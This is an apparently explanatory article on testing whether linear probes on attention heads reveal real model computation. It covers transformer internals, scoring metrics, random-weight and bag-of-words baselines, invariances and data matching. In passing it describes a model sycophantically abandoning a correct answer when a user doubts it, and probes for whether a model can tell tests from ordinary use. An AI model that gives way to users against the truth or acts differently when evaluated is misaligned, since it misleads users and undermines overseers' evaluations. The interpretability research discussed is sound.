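# How to test whether interpretability signals from attention heads reflect real model computation

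## Attention heads, the residual stream and probes

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. In a large language model, many of those numbers come from attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of a text to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers often search them with probes, which are simple classifiers. They record each head's output on many texts, train a probe to predict some property from that output, and measure its accuracy on unseen texts. When accuracy is high, they commonly report that the head encodes the property.

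A user might ask a model which pair lived closer together in time, the Stegosaurus and the T-Rex or the T-Rex and humans. The model correctly answers the T-Rex and humans. When the user doubts this, the model sometimes keeps its answer and sometimes apologises and switches to the wrong one, which is a form of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) collected such dialogues from two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and trained a probe on each attention head to tell the two outcomes apart. The probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers scored highly.

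The probe's score alone cannot show that the model works out in one of those heads whether it will give way, and then acts on the result. The head may be passing along something that an earlier layer computed. The probe may be detecting hard questions, on which the model gives way more often. With hundreds of heads, the best one will score well partly by chance. Or the signal may be real, but nothing later in the model uses it. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a head does and where its output goes.

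### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. In the smallest model in Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. That model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers.

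Let x_i be the residual stream at token i as it enters a layer, before attention. The layer works on a rescaled copy of x_i. The equations below omit this rescaling, called normalisation, and any constant terms. They follow the full account in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A head first decides how much weight to give each token. It multiplies the stream at the current token by one learned matrix to get a query, and the stream at each token up to and including the current one by another to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d_k, is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

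a_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_k

A third matrix turns the stream at each token into a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, which squeezes 4,096 numbers into 128. The head then averages the value vectors with the attention weights:

z_h = Σ_j a_ij v_j

This short vector z_h is the head output. It is too short to add to the stream, so the output projection, W_O^h for head h, maps it back up to 4,096 numbers. The product W_O^h z_h is the head contribution. Adding the contributions of all the heads gives the stream after attention:

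x' = x + Σ_h W_O^h z_h

Next, the feed-forward block (or MLP) multiplies x' by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream, so that x'' = x' + MLP(x'). As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP processes the information that has arrived at one position. In the dinosaur dialogue, only attention can bring the user's doubt to the token where the model starts its second answer.

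Textbooks and software usually describe the attention step as joining the 32 head outputs end to end and multiplying the result by a single matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the sum above, because W_O can be split into one block per head. Writing the step as a sum lets researchers examine what one head added.

Llama 3 8B has only 8 sets of key and value matrices for its 32 heads, so four heads share each set and average the same value vectors with different weights. What a probe finds in one of these heads may well also appear in the other three. Head size also need not equal the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a 9-billion-parameter model with a stream of 3,584 numbers and 16 heads of 256 each, or 4,096 in total.

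The Gemma models also depart from the plain sum. Gemma 2 normalises the output of the attention block as well as its input, before adding it to the stream. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) keeps this arrangement, and so does Gemma 4, according to Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The normalisation in question, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. With A for the sum of head contributions, r for its root mean square and g for the learned factors (⊙ means entry by entry), the step becomes

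x' = x + g ⊙ A / r

Since A is a sum, each head still has a share, g ⊙ W_O^h z_h / r. But r depends on every head in the layer, so a very large output from one head shrinks the other heads' shares even if their outputs haven't changed. Measuring head contributions in Gemma 3, one of the two models in the sycophancy study, therefore requires first multiplying each head's output by g and dividing by r.

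### Where to read the activations

A researcher can record the model's activations at six points in a layer. The short names below come from TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing activations, and appear in its source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). The sizes are for one token in Llama 3 8B.

| Point | Symbol | Name in software | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
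| Stream before attention | x | resid_pre | 4,096 |
| Head output | z_h | z | 128 for each of 32 heads |
| Head contribution | W_O^h z_h | result | 4,096 for each of 32 heads |
| Attention-block output | Σ_h W_O^h z_h | attn_out | 4,096 |
| Stream after attention | x' | resid_mid | 4,096 |
| Stream after the MLP | x'' | resid_post | 4,096 |

When some researchers speak of probing "after the residual stream", they mean reading the stream after the head's contribution has been added to it, at x', at x'' or in a later layer. The phrase makes little sense literally, because the stream runs through the whole model.

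"Head output" is also ambiguous, since authors use it for both z_h and W_O^h z_h. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed heads for truthfulness and then steered them. They describe the vector they probed as what the head will contribute to the residual stream, but their equations take it before the output projection, so it is z_h.

Hook names in TransformerLens can also mislead. Newer versions of the library use different names, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one of them, attn.hook_out, both as the stream after attention and as the attention-block output. Those two vectors differ by x. The page also maps the old name for head contributions to a single vector per token, rather than one per head. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a compatibility mode that restores the old names, but a name doesn't guarantee what the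 tensor holds. It is safer to compute Σ_h W_O^h z_h by hand and compare it with the stored vector. If they match, the stored vector is the attention-block output; if they match only after subtracting x from the stored vector, it is the stream. For a Gemma model, the comparison has to include the extra normalisation. Someone who mistakes the attention-block output for the stream will report that a signal is present in the stream after reading a vector that lacks everything earlier layers wrote.

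### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. Let r be the activation vector at the chosen point and y the label, 1 if the model gave way and 0 if it held firm. The probe computes

p = σ(w · r + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and reads p as the probability that y is 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the average cross-entropy loss small. The loss on one example is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so confident mistakes cost the most. Nothing in the language model changes. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and w is the direction at right angles to it. On a head output the probe has 128 weights to fit. On the stream it has 4,096, and the extra freedom alone can raise or lower its score when examples are few.

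A head has a separate output at every token, so the researcher must also choose where in the text to read. A probe meant to predict whether a model will abandon its first answer has to read the head's output before the second answer begins. Otherwise, the probe can just detect an apology in the second answer.

Li and colleagues made 5,918 question-answer pairs by matching questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers. They ran each pair through LLaMA 7B and recorded every head's output at the last token. They randomly assigned four fifths of the pairs to training and the rest to validation, then trained one probe per head to classify answers as true or false. Many probes performed at about chance. The best, trained on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly.

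Li and colleagues compare the probe's 83.3% accuracy with 50%, the score expected from random guessing. But TruthfulQA offers on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a classifier that ignored the activations and labelled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. Accuracy depends on how common each label is and on the cut-off above which p counts as a yes.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three positive dialogues, in which the model gave way, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones, in which it held firm, score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly (it fails on 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6,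 or about 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe's accuracy is only 3/5. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 on new data means that the probe ranks the examples backwards, usually because the training and test data differ or the labels contain a mistake.

### Four claims about one signal

"This head encodes sycophancy" can mean at least four things:

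1. The label is decodable at the head. A probe on z_h predicts, for new dialogues, whether the model gives way.
2. The signal reaches the stream. A probe on x', or on the stream further along, predicts it as well.
3. This head put it there. The stream carries the signal at this token because of W_O^h z_h, and without that contribution the signal would be weaker or absent.
4. The model uses it. Changing the signal, and as little else as possible, changes how often the model gives way.

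Genadi and colleagues take high probe accuracy to show that an activation contains information predictive of sycophancy. A probe by itself can show only this property, which is called decodability.

A label can be decodable in z_h and still be hard to find in the stream. The output projection may shrink the direction that the probe relied on, and adding x and the contributions of 31 other heads makes what is left harder to detect. Some components may also remove information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons read part of the stream and write back its negative.

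Finding the label in the stream after attention is weak evidence about what the head contributed. Suppose a head gives all its weight to the current token. Its output z_h is then just W_V x, a compressed copy of what the stream already held. If x carried the label, probes on z_h and x' may well both succeed, which looks like a signal travelling from the head into the stream, although the head added nothing new. A head that fetches the user's doubt from an earlier token does bring new information to the current token, even though it did not compute that information from scratch. The useful comparison is therefore between z_h and x, the stream before attention at the same token.

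Later layers may ignore what a head writes, so finding information in a head's output does not show that the model uses it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how researchers learned this with attention weights in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Early studies took a head's strong attention to a word as a sign that the word mattered to the prediction. Later experiments produced the same predictions from very different attention patterns, and removing the words with the most attention often changed little. Kadem and Zheng conclude that observation can suggest which patterns matter, but only intervening on the model can show it. Similarly, a probe can suggest that the model uses a property, but confirming it requires an intervention. A poor probe score does not rule out use either, since the model may spread a property over several heads or store it in a form that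 a linear probe cannot detect.

Even good evidence for all four claims would cover only one label on one kind of prompt, and a head may do something quite different on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joined the pieces of long words.

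## How the architecture can put a signal in a head

A probe can predict a label from a head's output even when the head does nothing specific to that label. The attention step averages vectors that already contain much information about the text, and a probe will use whatever part of that information correlates with the label. If the model backs down more often on questions about dinosaurs, a probe that seems to detect whether it will back down may be detecting the word "Stegosaurus" instead.

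### Mixing

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which are compressed copies of the stream at the current and earlier tokens. In the first layer (layer 0), the stream holds only token embeddings, the learned vectors for the items in the model's vocabulary. In Llama 3, a token's position affects the attention weights but not the values, so a value vector in layer 0 depends only on the token's identity.

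Suppose a layer-0 head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens. Write e_t for the normalised embedding of vocabulary item t and c_t for the number of times it occurs. Then

z_h = (1/n) Σ_t c_t W_V e_t

and the score of a linear probe is

w · z_h + b = b + Σ_t (c_t / n) (w · W_V e_t)

Each vocabulary item has one fixed weight, w · W_V e_t, and the score adds up these weights in proportion to how often the items occur. The score is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. A probe can also recover the text's length, n, from the average, because every text begins with the same start marker, whose share of the average is 1/n. If the model gives in more often after a long first answer, a probe could do well just by measuring length.

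Heads in later layers also receive all this, because the embeddings stay in the running sum while other layers add to it. Embeddings can hold more than one might expect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a linear probe trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M (a small open model), averaged over the tokens of each place's name. At layer 0, before any attention, the probe already reached an R² of about 0.45. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, and it would be about zero for a probe that always guessed the average location.

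Two checks that take little compute can detect mixing. The first trains probes on the layer-0 heads, using the same examples and split as for the rest of the model. The second trains a bag-of-words classifier on the text up to the probed token. If the best middle-layer head has an AUROC of 0.85 and the best layer-0 head has 0.80, the words in the prompt account for most of the result, and only the gap of 0.05 could come from later computation.

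The two baselines can give different scores. The bag-of-words classifier fits a separate weight for every word and may do badly with only a few hundred examples. A layer-0 probe on a Llama 3 head fits 128 weights and benefits from trained embeddings, which tend to place words of similar meaning close together. A layer-0 head's output can also carry a little more information than a bag of words, because its attention weights depend on the tokens and the distances between them, so the head can, for instance, pick out the previous token. Using whichever baseline scores higher is safest.

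A middle-layer head that only equals the baseline may still compute the property, but in a different way that happens to produce the same score. Training a second probe on the head output together with the bag-of-words score can test this. If this probe does no better on unseen texts than the bag-of-words score alone, it has detected no information in the head beyond what the words provide.

### Untrained weights

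Even in an untrained network with random weights, activations differ from text to text. At a typical initialisation the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero, so the softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. The head output is then roughly an average of randomly projected embeddings. Random projections tend to keep different averages apart, so a probe has ample information for classifying texts.

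In a 2009 experiment, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The language-model version of the experiment uses 300 sentences from film reviews and BERT, an early language model, with entirely random weights. Several principal components of BERT's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% level, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. It would not rule out an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

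For such cases *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis on B copies of the model with freshly drawn weights. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 copies it is about 0.0099. The researchers ran this test with 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 review sentences. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers beat the random copies. The sentiment probes used whole layers, averaged over the sentence, rather than single heads. But an untrained head computes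 something close to such an average, so the same caution applies to heads. The probe's accuracy can't settle whether BERT represents sentiment in some richer way.

Random networks can also produce structure that looks interpretable to people. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one concept. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text for each and allowing 32 active latents per token. They did this for five versions of each model:

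- the trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, redrawn at random with the same mean and variance;
- a copy redrawn in the same way, but with the trained embeddings and output vocabulary matrix kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control: the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time.

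Latents were scored by having Llama 3.1 70B describe what activates each one, then judge from the description whether highlighted tokens in further examples activated it. In Pythia 6.9B, the AUROC curves for the trained model and the randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest model sizes.

The control helps to explain why. Unlike the control, all three randomised versions give each word the same vector every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a single word even in a random network. The description "activates on this word" then easily scores well. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. This number grew from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, so training does make a difference that the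 description scores did not reflect.

Which weights to randomise depends on what the baseline has to rule out. If all of them are randomised, including the embeddings, the activations still identify each word but no longer reflect similarity of meaning, so a probe gets no help on words it never saw in training. Randomising only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings is a stricter baseline, which shows whether the trained layers add anything to the embeddings. In the place-name experiment, passing the trained embeddings through 100 sets of random layers lowered R² from about 0.45 to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly, to about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the trained layers contribute to the map, but much of it is already in the embeddings. With random embeddings as the baseline, the whole 0.45 would probably have looked like a result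 of the model's computation.

Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialised copy sometimes shows a clear difference. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well the activations of one head in Llama 3.1 8B predict those of another. The relationship is strong in the trained model, but fewer than 5% of head pairs in the randomly initialised copy exceeded an R² of 0.10. This redundancy comes from training, and it means a signal in one head will often appear in others.

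For a head study, a sensible randomised control keeps the model's embeddings and redraws the other weights at random, at their original scale. Heap and colleagues found that copies with matched weight sizes resembled the trained model more closely than the real initialisation did, so they are the harder baseline to beat. The researcher then repeats the full search over heads on each copy and compares its best score with the trained model's best score. If the trained model scores higher, training made the label easier to read, but this doesn't show that the model uses the label.

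### Arbitrary coordinates

The 128 numbers in a head output have no fixed meaning, because the model can express the same computation in many different coordinates. Let A be any invertible 128 × 128 matrix. Replace W_V^h by A W_V^h and W_O^h by W_O^h A⁻¹. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so they stay the same, and the new head output is

z' = Σ_j a_ij A W_V^h x_j = A z

The new head contribution is

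(W_O^h A⁻¹)(A z) = W_O^h z

which is exactly the old one. The residual stream, all later layers and the model's answers stay as they were. If the value vectors include a constant term, A has to multiply that too. As *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) puts it in a lemma, only the product of the value and output matrices is identifiable from what the attention step produces.

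Many common measurements on z do change. For example, the head outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to about 0.98. Their lengths grow from 1.4 to about 10. The variance along the first coordinate grows a hundredfold, which may make that coordinate the first principal component. Someone could report that the head represents the two inputs as unrelated or as nearly identical, even though the model would behave the same way in both cases.

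If an invertible matrix A multiplies the inputs to an ordinary linear probe, changing the probe's weights from w to w' = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ w gives every example the same score as before. However, most researchers penalise the squared length of w (L2 regularisation) to limit overfitting, and w' generally has a different length. For example, if A multiplies everything by 10, the same boundary needs weights a tenth as large, so the penalty is a hundred times smaller. Training may then choose a different boundary, which may perform differently on new data.

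Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they withstand. They work through the corresponding freedom in queries and keys, but the sorting applies equally to z:

| Measured on z | Any invertible A | Rotation plus one overall scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of an unpenalised probe; number of independent directions | Same | Same | Same |
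| Cosines; share of variance in each principal component | Changes | Same | Same |
| Lengths; distances; L2-penalised probes | Changes | Changes | Same |

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of that set is a fact about the model people actually use. They reply that it is a fact about those weights and the training run that produced them. A broader claim requires showing that the geometry recurs in other runs.

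Engineers also make such changes on purpose when they compress models. *FPTQuant* (2025) merges an invertible matrix into the value weights and its inverse into the output weights, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations in the same place. A probe trained on the original model's head outputs may fail on the transformed version, even though the two versions give the same answers before compression.

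Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. Researchers sometimes decide which heads to delete by ranking them on gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes with its weights. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of a sentiment classifier in a way that left all its predictions the same but changed the ranking. The two rankings disagreed on only 4 of the 22 heads to delete, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. This was the largest failure in 14 such tests, which examined gradients rather than probes. The imbalances may be mild in models that haven't been deliberately rescaled. In eight public models, Kim could even out the paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

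Choosing heads by a measurement on raw z is risky for the same reason. *HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be truthful from head outputs taken before the output projection, using standardised activations and L2-penalised probes. Its main method selects the head with the highest AUROC on the training data. A faster alternative selects the head with the largest raw distance between its average outputs on true and false examples. Multiplying one head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 could make the faster method select that head without changing anything the model does.

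Standardising each of the 128 numbers corrects for an A that rescales them separately, but not for one that mixes them. Whitening corrects for both by multiplying z by a matrix that makes the variance 1 in every direction. The whitened versions of z and Az differ only by a rotation, which does not change an L2 penalty. Whitening needs many more examples than the head has dimensions. For lengths and cosines, it is simpler to measure the head contribution W_O^h z_h, which A does not affect. A direct test is to draw a random A, use it to change the weights, confirm that the model's outputs match, and repeat the analysis. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that the match is exact in algebra but not always in the rounded numbers that a computer stores, so it is worth running the test at high precision.

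Randomly rotating the activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a possible baseline, is useless for a probe retrained on the rotated vectors because the rotation cannot change the probe's score.

In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share value vectors must also share A. Llama 3 8B therefore has 8 free choices of A per layer, one for each group of four heads. Within a group, a probe direction from one head has a definite meaning in the others, so it makes sense to test whether a probe trained on one head also works on the rest. Heads in different groups have unrelated coordinates, so the cosine between their probe weights is meaningless.

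### The output projection

The output projection maps 128 numbers to 4,096, so it normally loses no information, though it can shrink the direction that a probe relies on. An unpenalised probe on W_O^h z_h alone would therefore do as well as one on z_h, however much the projection had shrunk the signal. The signal's size matters relative to everything else in the residual stream.

Class averages give a quick check of how much a head shifts the residual stream. Let δ be the head's average output when the model gives way minus its average output when the model holds firm. The head's average contribution to the stream then differs by W_O^h δ between the two groups. If this difference has a length of 0.1 and the stream's standard deviation along the same direction is 5, the head shifts the stream by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Other heads can cancel this shift, so the comparison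 should include the summed output of the attention block.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions the attention block really uses. They recorded 10 million vectors at each of several points in a model and computed the singular values σ_k, which describe how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they computed the effective rank:

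p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j, effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Attention-block outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of the attention outputs was about 2,520 out of 4,096. Keeping only the strongest 39.1% of directions in the attention outputs was enough to recover over 99% of the prediction loss that the model incurs when the whole output is set to zero. The same test on the residual stream required 96.9%.

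A layer's heads write into overlapping parts of the stream, and many directions there matter little for predicting ordinary text. A probe on z_h may rely on a direction that ends up among these, but that direction could still matter for the behavior the probe's label describes. For example, giving way to a doubtful user is rare in ordinary text, so its effect could easily fit into the last 1% of the loss.

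The headline contrast between attention outputs and the stream also doesn't hold in every case. Wang and colleagues found a higher effective rank for attention outputs than for the stream in Qwen3 8B on computer code (2,410 versus 2,000) and in Qwen3 4B on general text (1,122 versus 990). The pattern held in models with and without grouped-query attention, so value sharing is an unlikely cause.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the output projection, which further compresses the joined head outputs. However, the change of basis from z to Az moves variation between the head outputs and the projection without changing their product. The product therefore has a definite effective rank, but how much of the collapse is due to the projection depends on the coordinates. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context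 Parallel Training*, found that the value vectors of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model are low-dimensional even before the projection, with a stable rank of about 0.5% of the maximum. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. A single very large direction can push it close to 1, so the 0.5% is not comparable with the 60%.

### Attention weights and the information they move

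A head in the dinosaur dialogue may put most of its weight on the user's words of doubt and still carry little of the doubt forward. The head contribution is

W_O^h z_h = Σ_j a_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j

so the amount that arrives from token j depends on the attention weight and on the length of the projected vector W_O^h W_V^h x_j. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple example: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. In GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors.

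A token can also receive a large attention weight but contribute little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted, projected vectors. BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the markers that begin and separate passages, but the vectors at those tokens are short, so their contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator marker, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the amount of attention on the separator has little effect on BERT's predictions.

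In models that write text, the same thing happens at the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. On average, 46.7% of the model's attention went to the first token, and in one layer 83% did. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing reduced the average to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in their models of about a million parameters, which may be too small to show it.

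A sink can also give a probe something to read. The first token sees only itself, so when every prompt starts with the same marker, its value vector v_1 is the same each time. The head output is

z_h = a_i1 v_1 + Σ_(j>1) a_ij v_j

and v_1 enters it in a varying amount, a_i1. A probe can pick up this amount, which shows roughly how much the head found elsewhere in the text. If hard questions leave a head with less to attend to, the probe may predict the label from how idle the head is. To check, one can train a probe on the single number a_i1 and compare its AUROC with that of the full probe.

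The natural replacement for an attention map, when studying what a head moves, is the length of a_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j for each token j. The product W_O^h W_V^h does not depend on A, which is why *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses it to describe heads. The length of the value vector alone, as in the GPT-2 example, does depend on A. But the length of a_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j measures only the size of what the head moves, and a long vector may contain nothing relevant to the label.

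The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* gives an example of attention maps failing to show where a model gets its information. It describes a toy model trained to look up one bit at a given address in a memory. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. For most addresses, though, attention from the final token barely concentrated on that cell. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, showed the bit's value moving across the layers towards the output.

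Some newer models have a second set of weights that can be misread in the same way. Attention Residuals, which the large Chinese model Kimi K3 uses, replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a learned softmax over the outputs of earlier layers. The block version uses fewer resources by applying the softmax to summaries of groups of layers. The softmax weights show directly how much each attention or MLP step draws on each earlier stage, so they can be mistaken for a direct measure of how information flows through the model.

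Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared two models of 0.6 billion parameters. One had learned its routing weights in training. The other was an ordinary model that Javadov loaded into the same software, with a fixed rule in place of learned routing. The rule gives the current block a bonus of β = 3, so that with S sources its weight is

e^β / (S − 1 + e^β)

This equals 0.95 for two sources and 0.74 for eight, and averages 0.840 over the model's layers, the same as the measured average. The second model's routing weights therefore followed entirely from the formula and did not depend on the input, although one could plot and interpret them like any others.

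Javadov then tested both models on 200 lookup questions with four possible answers each, removing one source at a time and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Before any removals, the models were about equally accurate, at 54% for learned routing and 56% for the fixed rule. In the fixed-rule model, only removing the current block had much effect. The table gives the results for the learned-routing model, where "Cost" is the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

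| Source removed | Weight in attention steps | Cost | Weight in MLP steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Even learned weights were a poor guide to what the model relied on. In the MLP steps, the current block had well over twice the weight of the embeddings, but removing the embeddings hurt performance five times as much as removing the current block. The last completed block had close to a tenth of the weight in both kinds of step, and removing it had almost no effect on performance.

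The evidence comes from one model of each kind and one artificial task, so the pattern may not appear in other models or tasks. The fixed rule also changes the ordinary model's outputs somewhat, although its weights still don't depend on the input. Because Javadov rescaled the remaining sources after each removal, a source that seemed unnecessary may hold information that the others can also supply.

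## Controls for the data, the probe and the choice of heads

A head may outscore both a bag-of-words classifier and an untrained network because of how the researcher collected the examples, trained the probe or picked the head. Controls for these mostly reuse stored activations and so take little compute, and it makes sense to run them before concluding anything about what a head does. The first controls are for the data, because if the positive prompts differ from the negative ones in some way unrelated to the property under study, no later statistical test will correct for it.

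### Matched data

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the activations of Qwen3 14B distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They took 250 problems of each type, using a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified every held-out problem correctly, and a permutation test gave p < 0.0002. But the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, layout and number of answer options, so a probe that detected only the benchmark would score just as well.

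Sahoo and colleagues then used the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response to predict each activation vector, subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, but the data don't establish this because each benchmark supplied exactly one label. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts therefore also subtracts the average difference between the labels, so a linear probe would have dropped to about chance even if the model did represent the three types of reasoning. Settling the question would require data with several benchmarks for each type of reasoning and several types within each benchmark.

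In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built data of this kind to study whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Earlier probes were trained on benchmark questions and user chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added user chats rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational items from a dialogue test. The table shows how often probes on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each group as a test.

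| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained only on benchmark questions and chats had learned the format. Training on all four groups corrected nearly all of its errors. But the conversational test items all came from one dataset, MuTual, and the new probe may just be recognising that dataset. Testing it on conversational items from a dataset not used in training would show whether it is.

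Length needs a control too. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chats 113, so Devbunova divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew as many chats as benchmark questions from each bin. Testing for a significant difference in length is a weaker check than matching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports no significant difference in length between its six classes of question, but the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual cut-off. In the same study, a classifier using only word frequencies reached 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

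Correct and incorrect prompts should also end with the same answer. For example, "What is the capital of France? Paris" is correct and "What is the capital of Italy? Paris" is incorrect, but both end with "Paris", so a probe on the last token cannot succeed just by detecting that word.

To test whether a probe relies on keywords, comparing malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary is more informative than deleting the keywords. In *The Illusion of Intent*, deleting the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper treats this drop as evidence that the probes rely on keywords, but losing the keywords alone would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance level. A score below 0.10 suggests that the deletion also shifted the activations systematically. The paper also compares prompts with shared vocabulary, which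 avoids this problem.

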